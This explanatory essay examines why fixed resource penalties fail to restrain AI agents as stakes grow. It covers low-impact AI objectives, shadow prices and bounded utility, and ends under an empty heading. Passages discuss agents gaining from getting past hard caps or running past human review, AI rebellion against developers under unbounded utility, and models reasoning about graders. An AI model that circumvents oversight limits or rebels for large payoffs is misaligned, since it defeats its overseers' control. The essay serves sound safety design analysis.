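# Why large stakes can outweigh fixed resource penalties in an agent's utility

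## What a resource penalty in an objective is

A resource penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts in an AI agent's objective for the compute, time, energy or money the agent uses. The objective is the quantity by which the agent ranks its options. For example, a designer might subtract one unit of utility per GPU-hour, which is an hour's work by one of the graphics processors on which most AI systems run. Suppose a task needs 50 GPU-hours, and using fewer achieves nothing. If success is worth 10 units, attempting the task yields 10 − 50 = −40 and doing nothing yields 0, so the agent declines. If success is worth 10,000 units, the penalty is still 50, so attempting the task yields 9,950 and the agent uses the 50 hours.

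A resource penalty that restrains an agent on small tasks may not restrain it on large ones, which is a problem if the designer meant it to work on every task. The extent of the problem depends on what "utility" means, what the objective penalizes, and whether the agent uses that objective to choose its actions.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure which outcome will follow, the standard theory ranks each act by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act.

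The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* considers a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order, and a resource penalty changes those gaps.

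The usual way to measure the gap between two outcomes' utilities is to offer a lottery. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the same encyclopedia, describes someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is therefore three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, because multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change any choice. So no outcome has an absolute utility, and "10 units" has no meaning until something else on the same scale has a number too.

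### The objective and its symbols

The agent in the opening case maximises

V · u(r) − c · r

Here r is the quantity of resources used, measured in GPU-hours, dollars, or another unit the designer chooses. The task score u(r) is how well the agent can expect to do the task with that quantity, from 0 for failure to 1 for full success. The stake V is the utility the agent gains from full success compared with failure. The penalty weight c is the utility the designer subtracts per unit of resource, and the penalty is linear because c is the same for every unit. The agent picks the plan, and therefore the r, that maximizes the whole expression.

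In the opening case, u(r) is 0 below 50 hours and 1 at 50 hours or more. If 50 hours gave only a 60% chance of success, u(50) would be 0.6, and the two attempts would have expected utilities of 6 − 50 = −44 and 6,000 − 50 = 5,950.

Researchers in AI safety know this form from work on a different quantity. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted an AI that would pursue a goal such as filtering spam without changing the world in any important way. They wrote its utility as

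U = u − μR

where u is an ordinary utility function for the active goal, R is a penalty for impact, and μ is a scaling factor that sets how much low impact matters relative to the goal. The idea is slightly older than the formula. Armstrong's post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) describes an AI that maximises U − R, with U equal to 1 for at least one paperclip and 0 for none, and adds that R will need a weight so that the AI does not simply do nothing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call the weighted subtraction the obvious way to combine a task with a demand for low impact, and they cite four papers that use it. (They write it as V − μP, where V is the value of the task as a whole, so their V corresponds to V · u(r) here and not to the stake alone.)

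Replacing μ with c and R with r turns the impact penalty into a resource penalty, which is much easier to define. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's candidate impact measures takes millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and finds the largest change that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of their values. GPU-hours, by contrast, can be metered. Resource use can also differ greatly from impact, since an agent could change a great deal with a few GPU-hours and one well-aimed message, or use thousands of hours on a calculation that nobody reads. Armstrong and Levinstein even exclude the AI's own electricity consumption, the kind of quantity a resource penalty measures, from their list of variables because it depends too directly on whether the AI is running.

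The trade-off does carry over. An agent with U = u − μR will accept more R if it gets enough u in return. Armstrong and Levinstein ask for a bounded u so that the AI cannot justify a large penalty by a large gain.

### Why a penalty weight means nothing on its own

Since utility has no natural unit, a penalty weight of 1 is neither strict nor lenient. Divide the whole objective by V, which changes no choice, and it becomes

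u(r) − (c/V) · r

Only the ratio of the hourly penalty c to the stake V affects behaviour. With a penalty of 1 per hour, raising the stake from 10 to 10,000 has the same effect as keeping the stake at 10 and cutting the penalty to 0.001 per hour. The total penalty for 50 hours would then be 0.05, and nobody would expect that to deter an agent from a task worth 10.

A team can easily weaken the penalty by mistake. If it re-scores its tasks on a scale four times as large and forgets to multiply c by four, the configuration file still shows the old penalty weight, but the penalty is now a quarter as large relative to the task scores.

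*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner under the pen name TurnTrout, divides impact by a number R instead of multiplying it by a weight c, so that c = 1/R. It describes R as an exchange rate between impact and utility. In one exercise, a team is about to launch a capable AI at R = 1 and plans to raise R modestly until the results are good. The team has a proof that catastrophic plans can become optimal only at an R at least twice as large as the one at which satisfactory plans do. The plan is still flawed because nobody has shown that R = 1 is safe. The proof limits the ratio between the two values of R but doesn't establish where either lies on the scale. Turner's remedy is to tie the scale to something concrete, by starting from the impact of making one paperclip and moving up in steps of that size.

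### A price, a limit and a hard cap

A designer can limit resource use without a penalty by writing the limit into the objective, so that the agent maximises u(r) subject to r ≤ B. Another option is to enforce a hard cap from outside the objective, for instance with a quota on a cloud account or a scheduler that stops the job after B hours.

TurnTrout uses household chores to compare the price with the limit. Mowing the lawn pays $20 and takes one hour, while delivering newspapers pays $45 and takes four. Someone with a limit of four hours, and no price on time within it, delivers the newspapers. Someone who prices time at $11.25 an hour mows the lawn, which nets $8.75, while the newspapers net nothing. If both payments are ten times larger and the price of time stays the same, mowing nets $188.75 and the newspapers net $405, so the person who prices time switches to the newspapers. Someone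 with a limit of three hours mows the lawn at either rate of pay, because multiplying every payment by ten does not change which of the permitted jobs pays best.

Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, objected that the penalty would let through a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, and said he would rather have a constraint. TurnTrout replied that utility in the post lies between 0 and 1, and that there are theoretical as well as computational reasons against constraints. This defence of the penalty depends heavily on utility being bounded.

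Recent work on agents built from large language models uses both resource limits and penalties for resource use. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives an agent two budgets, one for tool calls and one for output tokens (the word fragments that a model generates). Each successful tool call or output token reduces the corresponding budget by one, and the remaining balance is part of the agent's state when it makes its next decision. The aim is to answer as correctly as possible without exceeding either budget. The objective doesn't trade correctness against resource use, so even a very valuable answer can't justify going over budget by one token.

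*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) applies its resource penalty by multiplying the reward rather than subtracting from it. At each step the agent can explore further or commit to an answer, and its reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, multiplied by a discount factor that depends on the actions it took. If the reward is also multiplied by a stake V, the amount lost to the discount grows in proportion to V. A discount factor of 0.9 takes 1 unit off a stake of 10 and 1,000 units off a stake of 10,000. As long as the discount itself stays the same, the agent's best policy is identical at both stakes, whereas with a subtracted penalty of 50 the best policy can change with the stake. Both designs can be called "cost-aware", so one has to look at the formula to know whether large stakes will outweigh the penalty.

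A limit in the objective and a hard cap may share the same B and may ordinarily lead to the same resource use, but they rely on different things. The limit works through the agent's own choices, so it covers only the consumption that r records and works only if the agent treats plans above B as inadmissible. The hard cap doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it depends on being enforced and leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. For example, if an agent that maximises V · u(r) with no cost term hits a 40-hour cap on the 50-hour task, it would still gain V by finding ten more hours elsewhere. If the 40-hour limit were in its objective, it would gain nothing by looking for them.

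Despite these drawbacks, a designer might choose a per-hour penalty, mostly because setting the limit B requires predicting how long the task will take. If B is 40 hours and the task needs 50, the agent achieves nothing. If B is 500, the agent has no reason to stop at a good result, since it may as well use the other 450 hours for the slightest improvement in its score. A penalty discourages that waste without anyone having to know in advance what the task requires. If the agent finds out halfway that it will need 60 hours instead of 50, it can weigh the penalty for the extra ten against the stake and decide whether to continue.

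Designers of language-model agents want much the same thing. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines efficiency by whether an agent's contribution to the outcome justifies the resources it consumes, and a resource penalty builds that comparison into the objective. *CostBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can find the cheapest way to use their tools in travel planning, calls cost awareness essential for efficient, economically rational behaviour where resources are scarce. This seems reasonable for tasks with a stake of 10, but the agent needs a decent estimate of what another hour will achieve. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* concludes that current research does not yet reliably connect records of cost with evidence of what the spending contributed.

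### An objective is not a training reward

All of this assumes that the agent compares plans by V · u(r) − c · r, or at least chooses as if it did. A planning program can do this literally. But many of today's agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which scores the network's behaviour with a numerical reward and adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can also subtract c · r from that reward, but the penalty then affects how the network is adjusted during training, and the trained network may or may not pursue the same objective.

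People disagree about whether agents trained by reinforcement learning come to value reward itself. TurnTrout's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward is not best understood as a kind of utility function, because it shapes the network's habits of thought, and that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disputes this and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an analysis from Redwood Research, points out that the question is hard to settle because pursuit of reward, a bundle of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. OpenAI (2026) reports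 on its alignment blog that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader wants, without special prompting. It counts this as evidence of underlying reward-seeking but a poor way to measure it, since a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them.

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of tasks with stakes near 10 and a penalty of 1 per GPU-hour. The model may learn a habit of stopping early, which might persist even on a task worth 10,000. Or it may learn to weigh the stakes against the penalty, in which case it will use GPU-hours freely when it estimates that the stakes are high. The two models could earn the same reward throughout training, because no training task had large stakes. The developer can predict the second model's behavior by comparing the stakes with the penalty, but this calculation is of little use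 for the first, so they would have to test at high stakes to find out which model training had produced.

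## When an agent pays a linear price for resources

An agent that maximises V · u(r) − c · r can work out how much to spend one hour at a time. Suppose its current plan uses r hours and it considers adding another. The extra hour raises the expected score by u(r + 1) − u(r), which is worth V times that amount, and it adds c to the penalty. The agent gains from the extra hour if

V · [u(r + 1) − u(r)] > c

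The left-hand side is the marginal gain. If the agent can buy resources in very small quantities, the marginal gain per hour becomes V · u′(r), where u′(r) is the slope of the score curve at r. The agent then stops at the quantity r* where

V · u′(r*) = c

This break-even rule relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each hour adds less to the score than the hour before. Once an hour adds less than its penalty, every later hour does too. Returns don't diminish this way on an all-or-nothing task that needs 50 GPU-hours, because the first 49 hours add nothing to the score and the 50th adds everything. An agent that applied the rule hour by hour would never start, even with a stake of 10,000. The agent has to compare whole plans instead, such as using all 50 hours or none.

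### Choosing between whole plans

TurnTrout proves a version of the rule for whole plans (Theorem 4 in the post), and it holds for returns of any shape. Take two plans, a and b, where b has the higher utility and uses at least as many hours. Here u stands for the utility of the whole plan, so it already includes the stake. The agent prefers b if

u(b) − c · r(b) > u(a) − c · r(a)

which rearranges to

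u(b) − u(a) > c · [r(b) − r(a)]

The costlier plan wins once its extra utility exceeds its weighted extra cost. (The original concerns impact rather than hours.)

In the household chores example, the choice between jobs depends on the extra pay for each extra hour. Mowing pays $20 for one hour, and the paper route pays $45 for four. The paper route therefore adds $25 for three more hours, or about $8.33 an hour, so it is better than mowing only for someone who values an hour at less than that. Someone who values an hour at $10 nets $10 from mowing but only $5 from the paper route, even though the route averages $11.25 an hour. For someone who values an hour at more than $20, neither job is worth doing.

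If mowing weren't available, the paper route would be worth taking at any price up to $11.25 an hour. So the price needed to deter an agent from a resource-heavy plan depends on what else it could do, and a good alternative that uses fewer resources lowers that price. Even so, at $11.25 an hour, a pay rise of just over 35% on both jobs is enough to make the worker switch from mowing to the paper route.

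TurnTrout also proves that the deals an agent takes get worse as the price falls. The first hour of work earns $20, and the next three earn $8.33 each. If those three hours had earned more per hour than the first, the agent would have skipped the one-hour plan and gone straight to the four-hour plan. So the jobs that a linear price can select show diminishing returns, even when the full list of jobs follows no pattern.

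### How spending grows with the stake

With diminishing returns, a larger stake always justifies at least as many hours as a smaller one. How many more depends on how quickly the marginal gain falls. In the examples below, c = 1 per GPU-hour and the agent books all its hours in advance.

Consider repeated attempts at one problem, where each attempt succeeds with the same probability p and the agent can recognise a correct answer. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so each attempt cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this against data from the Pythia family of language models on 128 mathematics problems, and found the expected exponential fall on each problem. If an attempt takes an hour and p is about 9.5%, the task score is

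u(r) = 1 − exp(−0.1r)

The marginal gain is 0.1V · exp(−0.1r). Setting it equal to 1 gives

r* = 10 ln(0.1V)

For stakes of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, the agent buys about 23, 69 and 115 hours. Each hundredfold increase in the stake adds 46 hours. Whatever the stake, the agent stops buying when the expected loss from failure, V · exp(−0.1r), has fallen to 10 units, so it accepts a 10% chance of failure at a stake of 100 but only a 0.001% chance at a stake of 1,000,000. At a stake of 10 or less, it buys nothing.

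A fixed price holds up fairly well here, since a stake ten thousand times larger leads to only five times the spending. But the agent in this example knows how hard its problem is. Suppose instead that it has no idea, and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average of (1 − p)^k over those values is 1/(k + 1). Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for average success gives the same result for a set of problems with uniformly spread success rates. With one attempt per hour, the task score becomes

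u(r) = 1 − 1/(1 + r)

The marginal gain from another hour is V/(1 + r)², which equals the price of 1 when r* = √V − 1. The agent now buys 9, 99 and 999 hours when V is 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000.

At a stake of 100, this agent uses less than half as much compute as the one with exponential returns, because its first few hours achieve a lot. At a stake of a million, it uses almost nine times as much. A designer who tested both agents only on low-stakes tasks would probably conclude, wrongly, that this one is more restrained.

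Real sets of problems can be worse still. Earlier experiments that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyse found that average failure falls roughly as a · k^(−b), where a and b are constants that vary with the model and the benchmark. Applying the break-even rule to that curve gives

r* = (abV/c)^(1/(1 + b))

When b is 1, spending grows with the square root of the stake, as in the last example. When b is 0.25, it grows as the stake to the power 0.8, so a hundredfold increase in the stake multiplies spending by about 40. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that b depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero. The more such problems there are, the smaller b is and the faster spending rises with the stake. Designers also know least about these problems, because one that the model solves once in 100,000 attempts will usually look impossible after 1,000.

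Finally, suppose that returns don't diminish. An agent has 1,000 documents to translate, each takes one GPU-hour, and the score is the fraction it completes, so u(r) = r/1,000. Every hour is worth V/1,000. The agent does nothing if the stake is below 1,000, because no hour is worth its price. If the stake is above 1,000, every hour is worth its price, so the agent translates everything, or uses all 400 GPU-hours if it can get only 400.

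| Stake V | Hours if u = 1 − exp(−0.1r) | Hours if u = 1 − 1/(1 + r) | Hours if u = r/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 99 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 115 | 999 | 1,000 |

The penalty weight is the same in every cell, so how badly a fixed penalty fails depends on the form of the returns. A designer might not notice the failure for a long time if returns are exponential. With proportional returns, the penalty either works or fails entirely, and a small increase in the stake can make it fail.

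### The shadow price of a limit

Suppose the designer wants the agent to use at most B hours and hopes that a price will achieve this. The price has to be at least as high as the marginal gain at B, or the agent will buy more. That marginal gain is the shadow price of the limit:

shadow price of B = V · u′(B)

The term comes from the mathematics of optimising under constraints. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, replaces a constraint with a term that the optimiser adds to its objective. For a limit of B hours, the new objective is

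V · u(r) + λ · (B − r)

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is chosen so that the best r equals B. Since λ · B is the same for every plan, the agent is in effect maximising V · u(r) − λ · r, which is the objective with a linear penalty of weight λ.

If some price leads the agent to use exactly B hours, its plan is also the best plan that uses at most B hours. Any higher-scoring plan within that limit would have no larger a bill, so the agent would have chosen it instead. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* extends this to objectives of any shape, though for some limits no price leads the agent to use exactly that many hours.

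The shadow price is proportional to the stake V, which makes it difficult for a designer to set the price. For the task with exponential returns and a limit of 50 hours, the slope of the score curve at the limit is about 0.00067, so the shadow price is 0.067 for a stake of 100, 6.7 for a stake of 10,000 and 674 for a stake of 1,000,000. A price of 6.7 stops the agent with a stake of 10,000 at 50 hours, but the agent with a stake of 1,000,000 buys 96 hours.

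The designer could charge everyone 674 per hour. The agent with a million at stake would then stop at 50 hours, but an agent with 10,000 at stake would buy only four hours and have about a one-in-three chance of success. Agents with stakes below about 6,740 would do nothing. A price that enforces B at one stake is too weak at larger stakes and needlessly strict at smaller ones.

The shadow price also measures how much an agent would gain by getting around a hard cap. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* describes it as the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the limit rises. If an outside scheduler stops the job at 50 hours and the objective has no cost term, another hour is worth roughly 0.067 to the agent with a stake of 100 and over 600 to the agent with a stake of a million. The cap may restrain both agents equally well, but the second has ten thousand times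 as much to gain from getting past it.

### Rescaling the task

The tenfold pay rise for the household chores is an example of TurnTrout's Proposition 12. Multiplying every plan's utility by the same positive constant never changes which plan the agent chooses under a limit, but it can change the choice under a price. To guarantee the same choice under a price, the designer must multiply the penalty by that constant too.

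When an agent pays a price for resources, misjudging the stake makes it buy the wrong amount. Suppose the agent's own estimate of V is 100 times too high. With exponential returns, it buys 46 hours too many. With the square-root rule, it buys about ten times as many hours as it should. Under a limit of B hours instead of a price, the same mistake doesn't change which plan it picks, provided that it overvalues every plan by the same factor.

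If the stake keeps growing, the penalty eventually stops affecting which plan the agent chooses. TurnTrout's Corollary 7 shows that, given a finite list of plans, an agent with a low enough penalty weight chooses the plan with the highest score, just as it would with no penalty. TurnTrout therefore describes low-impact agents as "naïve maximizers in the limit". Raising the stake enough has the same effect as lowering the weight enough. If the best plan uses r hours and scores d more than the runner-up, any stake above c · r/d guarantees that the agent chooses it.

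That bound can be enormous. TurnTrout points out that when a computer stores scores as 32-bit numbers, two plans' scores might differ by only one part in ten million. If the best plan takes 1,000 hours and c is 1, the bound on the stake is ten billion. The large bound offers less protection than it seems to, because at a far smaller stake the agent may already choose the second- or third-best plan, which uses nearly as many resources.

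At the other extreme, when the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the agent picks a plan that minimizes it, however valuable the alternatives are. In TurnTrout's example, one plan has an impact of 0.99 and a score of zero, and another has an impact of 1 and a score of a billion. If the weight is above 100 billion, the agent chooses the plan that scores zero to reduce its impact by 0.01.

### Paying for thought

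Researchers who study rational deliberation have long treated this kind of trade-off as desirable. Thinking takes time and energy, so an agent that thinks before it acts has to decide when to stop. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility while accounting for the resources deliberation uses.

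In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this break-even rule into a procedure for computer programs, with computations in place of hours. As Russell (2013) describes it in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, the program keeps taking the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost until none has a positive net value, then makes the best move found. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, report that an Othello program built along these lines soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

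The value of computation is the net benefit of a computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the expected utility of the best action after the computation, minus the expected utility of the best action before it, minus the computation's cost.

With a 60% chance of rain, the walker has an expected utility of 5 from taking the umbrella and 4 from leaving it. With a perfect forecast, the walker would take the umbrella on rainy days, for a utility of 5, and leave it on dry days, for a utility of 10. Their expected utility would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The forecast is therefore worth 2, and the walker should consult it if the penalty for doing so is less than 2. If the utility of every outcome were 100 times as large, the forecast would be worth 200.

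Thinking more has value only when it might change the decision, so a large stake alone isn't enough to justify it. If rain were certain, the walker would gain nothing from checking the forecast, however much they hated getting wet.

The theory also covers agents that check their progress and stop early, which changes the earlier figures considerably. Suppose each hourly attempt has a known 9.5% chance of success and the agent stops once it succeeds. A failure doesn't alter the odds of the next attempt, so every attempt has an expected gain of 0.095V. If the stake is above about 10.5, the agent continues until it succeeds. This takes about 10.5 hours on average, however large the stake, but a single run can last any length of time. With a stake of 20, there is a 13.5% chance that the first 20 attempts all fail and the total penalty ends up exceeding the value of the task. The agent is still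 right to continue, because it can't recover the hours already spent, and the next hour has an expected gain of 1.9 against a penalty of 1.

If the agent doesn't know p and treats all values as equally likely, then after n failures it expects the next attempt to succeed with probability 1/(n + 2), so it gives up after V − 2 failures. It makes at most 98 attempts with a stake of 100, and at most 999,998 with a stake of a million. The average number of attempts rises only from about 5 to about 14, because most runs succeed early. Monitoring the average bill would therefore reveal little of the growth in the longest possible run, which is roughly proportional to the stake.

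In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove general results of this kind for an agent whose computations each have a fixed cost c. On average, the optimal agent performs at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by c. A perfect forecast is worth 2 to the walker, so a cost of 0.1 per minute of weather research limits the average to 20 minutes. If the outcomes matter 100 times as much, the limit is 2,000 minutes.

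These limits apply to the average. Hay and colleagues show by example that an optimal agent can sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. In their example, the evidence for and against an option can keep cancelling out, and each time it does, the agent has as much reason to continue as it had at the start. Longer runs are less likely, but a run of any length is possible.

Some problems do have a firm maximum number of simulations. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between one option with a known success rate and another whose rate could be anything from 0 to 1. When success is worth 1, the optimal agent runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. When success is worth V, the maximum is V/(4c) − 3, so at c = 1 it is 22 simulations for a stake of 100 and 249,997 for a stake of a million.

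De Sabbata and colleagues apply the value of computation to language models. They reward a chain of reasoning for how much it raises the log probability of the correct answer, and subtract a fixed amount for every token. Models trained with this reward wrote shorter reasoning on easy questions than on hard ones. But the reward has no term for how much a question matters, so reasoning that is equally long and equally helpful would get the same score on a medical question as on a trivia question. The method trains a model to respond to difficulty, which affects u(r), but not directly to V.

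### When more spending on larger stakes is wanted

Under the theory of deliberation, an agent should use more computation when the stakes are larger, because the theory treats computation as a real loss of utility, measured on the same scale as the benefit. A hospital would want a diagnostic program to use more computation on a possible stroke than on a mild rash. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes using the expected value of computation in a high-stakes medical setting to control how much computation a program does on a problem before it acts.

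The same reasoning applies to GPU-hours if c is what an hour really costs the operator and V is what success is really worth to them. In the example with exponential returns and a stake of a million, the agent should then use 115 hours. A limit of 50 hours would save 65 units in fees, but it would leave a 0.67% chance of failure, which is an expected loss of about 6,700 units. Here the limit is the mistake, and the price does what the operator wants. (This assumes that the agent's purchases don't make hours scarcer for everyone else, in which case the price ought to rise with use.)

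A fixed price defeats the purpose of a limit when the reason for the limit is unrelated to the cost of an hour. Suppose a laboratory wants an experimental agent to stop after 50 hours so that a person can review its work before it continues. The review is just as useful when the task is worth a million as when it is worth 100, and probably more so. An agent that pays 1 unit per hour will stop well before 50 hours on the small task, but on the large one it will run without review for 115 hours with exponential returns, or 999 with the square-root rule.

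Russell and Subramanian's own proposal is closer to a limit than to a price. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as possible on the machine it has. The machine's speed and memory are fixed, however important the task is. A designer who wants both thrift and a review could likewise charge the true cost of each hour and have a scheduler stop the job at 50 hours. The price would then discourage waste on small tasks, and the scheduler would have to limit the time spent on large ones.

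## Bounded and unbounded utilities

Suppose an agent loses utility c for each unit of a resource it uses. The most it will plan to use then depends on the largest stake it can face. If no task is worth more than V to the agent, it never prefers a plan that uses at least V/c units over doing nothing. If its stakes have no upper limit, there is no upper limit on how much it might be willing to use.

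### The largest bill an agent will accept

To prove the limit, let doing nothing yield 0. A plan that uses r units and achieves a task score of u yields V · u − c · r. Since u can't exceed 1, the yield is at most V − c · r, which is above 0 only if

r < V/c

With a maximum stake V of 10,000 and a penalty c of 1 per GPU-hour, the agent would rather do nothing than carry out a plan that takes 10,000 GPU-hours or more. This is true for any form of returns. The units of utility don't matter either, because V/c is a number of GPU-hours.

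If the agent doesn't know how long a plan will take, r is the expected number of hours. For example, the agent that retries a problem until it succeeds has a limit of 20 hours at a stake of 20, but an unlucky run can exceed that limit. Each time the agent reconsiders, the limit applies only to the remaining hours.

The proof also assumes that doing nothing is no worse than failing. Suppose the best possible outcome has a utility of 0, but a disaster worth −1 billion will happen unless the agent acts. The agent will then use up to a billion hours to prevent the disaster, even though its utility never rises above 0. A designer who wants to limit the hours it uses therefore has to bound its utility from below as well as from above.

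By contrast, a utility function is unbounded above if, for any number, some outcome has a greater utility. So for any penalty c per unit of resource and any quantity r, some outcome is worth more than c · r, and the agent will use r units if they are enough to secure it. At a penalty of 1 per hour, an outcome worth 1,000,001 justifies using a million hours. If the designer raises the penalty to 1,000 per hour, an outcome worth just over a billion justifies the same use.

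If an agent's utility is unbounded, then for any fixed resource penalty, some outcome is worth enough to outweigh it, but the agent may not be able to bring that outcome about. An agent that only processes invoices may behave the same way with a bounded or an unbounded utility function, because no invoice is worth much. The difference matters when an agent finds an opportunity that its designer didn't think of.

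Armstrong and Levinstein bound u in their low-impact objective for this reason, on the condition that performance close to the maximum should not be too difficult to obtain. An AI that scores 1 for making at least one paperclip easily meets this condition. If the score gradually approached 1 as the number of paperclips rose into the billions, it would still be bounded, but the AI could always gain by building another factory. They also leave the penalty R unbounded, so that more impact always brings a larger penalty.

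### Hobson's objection and TurnTrout's reply

Donald Hobson's objection uses an extreme case of unbounded utility, a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000. A designer would need a penalty weight above 10^950 to make the AI reject it. TurnTrout answers that utility lies between 0 and 1. The plan can then gain at most 1, and any weight above 10^−50 blocks it.

TurnTrout also replied that there is no problem if the post's Theorem 11 applies. The theorem gives conditions under which some penalty weights allow useful plans but no catastrophic ones. Suppose every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10, the reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, and the best reasonable plan scores 0.3 more than the worst reasonable one. A catastrophic plan gains at most 1 for an impact of at least 10, so it can't beat a harmless plan at any weight above 0.1. The best reasonable plan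 gains at least 0.3 over anything worse than reasonable, for an impact of at most 1, so the AI does acceptable work at any weight below 0.3. Weights between 0.1 and 0.3 are therefore safe and useful. If a catastrophic plan scored 1,000, ruling it out would take a weight above 100, and the AI would do nothing useful at that weight.

So the reply does answer Hobson if the bound is a real limit on what the AI cares about, and not just a change of units. Dividing Hobson's utilities by 10^1000 would put them all between 0 and 1, but to describe the same AI, we would have to divide the penalty weight by 10^1000 too, and the AI would still choose the plan. An ordinary plan that scored 1 would now score 10^−1000, so the differences between reasonable plans would be far smaller than 0.3 and the range of safe weights would disappear. To get the protection, the designer has to build an AI that values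 the best imaginable outcome only a little more than a job done well.

### Small chances of enormous gains

An agent doesn't need to be able to secure an enormous gain for the gain to affect its choices. If r hours give it a probability p of gaining V, and it would otherwise gain nothing, it pays whenever

p · V > c · r

A one-in-a-billion chance of gaining 10^15 units of utility is worth a million units in expectation. With a penalty of 1 unit per GPU-hour, the agent would use up to a million GPU-hours for that chance, and it would almost certainly get nothing for them. If its utility is unbounded, then for any probability above zero, some possible gain is large enough to outweigh the penalty. If the most it can gain is 10,000 units, a one-in-a-billion chance is worth at most 0.00001 units, which justifies less than a twentieth of a second on one GPU.

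Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger talks Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal hardly believes the promise, but the mugger can always make it large enough to outweigh his doubt. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI deciding whether to rebel against its developers. If the AI's utility has no upper bound, some possible payoff would make it rebel, however much the developers offer for its cooperation and however small it thinks its chance of success is.

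An agent can resist the mugger by finding larger promises less credible, but only if its probabilities fall fast enough. If it gives a promise of N a probability of 1/N², the promise is worth 1/N, so larger promises are worth less. If the probability is 1/√N, the promise is worth √N, and the mugger can succeed by raising N. With an unbounded utility, the designer therefore relies on the agent's beliefs about far-fetched possibilities, and those beliefs are hard to test. A bound of V works whatever the agent believes, because a gain with probability p can't be worth more than p · V.

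### What a bound costs

A bounded agent is almost indifferent between outcomes near its maximum, even if people care a great deal about the difference. Suppose an agent plans rescues, and saving n people has a utility of

10,000 · (1 − exp(−n/1,000))

Suppose an agent has a bounded utility function in which saving 10,000 people is worth 9,999.55 and saving a million is worth 10,000. If each GPU-hour subtracts 1 from its utility, the agent wouldn't use one more hour to save the other 990,000 people. It would also choose to save 10,000 people for certain over a 99.99% chance of saving a million.

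Stretching the curve creates a different problem. If the designer replaces 1,000 with a billion in the formula, the agent distinguishes clearly between saving 10,000 people and saving a million. But saving 10,000 people is now worth only 0.1, so the agent won't use an hour of compute on it. The designer could lower the penalty to compensate, but that would raise the V/c limit by the same factor.

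The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a chain of trades to show how hard it is to avoid both kinds of trouble. An agent starts with a guaranteed prize and is offered a series of trades, each of which makes the prize ten times larger but multiplies the chance of winning it by 0.999. Each trade looks good by itself, but after 20,000 of them the chance of winning is about two in a billion. An agent that accepts every trade and has consistent preferences must prefer that chance to the original prize. An agent with bounded utility eventually turns down a slightly riskier prize that is ten times as large, because the larger prize adds less utility than the 0.1% reduction in the chance of winning takes away.

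How much a low bound on utility matters depends on the agent's job. It does almost no harm in a spam filter, because nobody needs a spam filter to risk everything for a tiny chance of a vast improvement in the world's email. But it would make an agent that allocates disaster relief ignore most of the people it could help.

### What a bound leaves open

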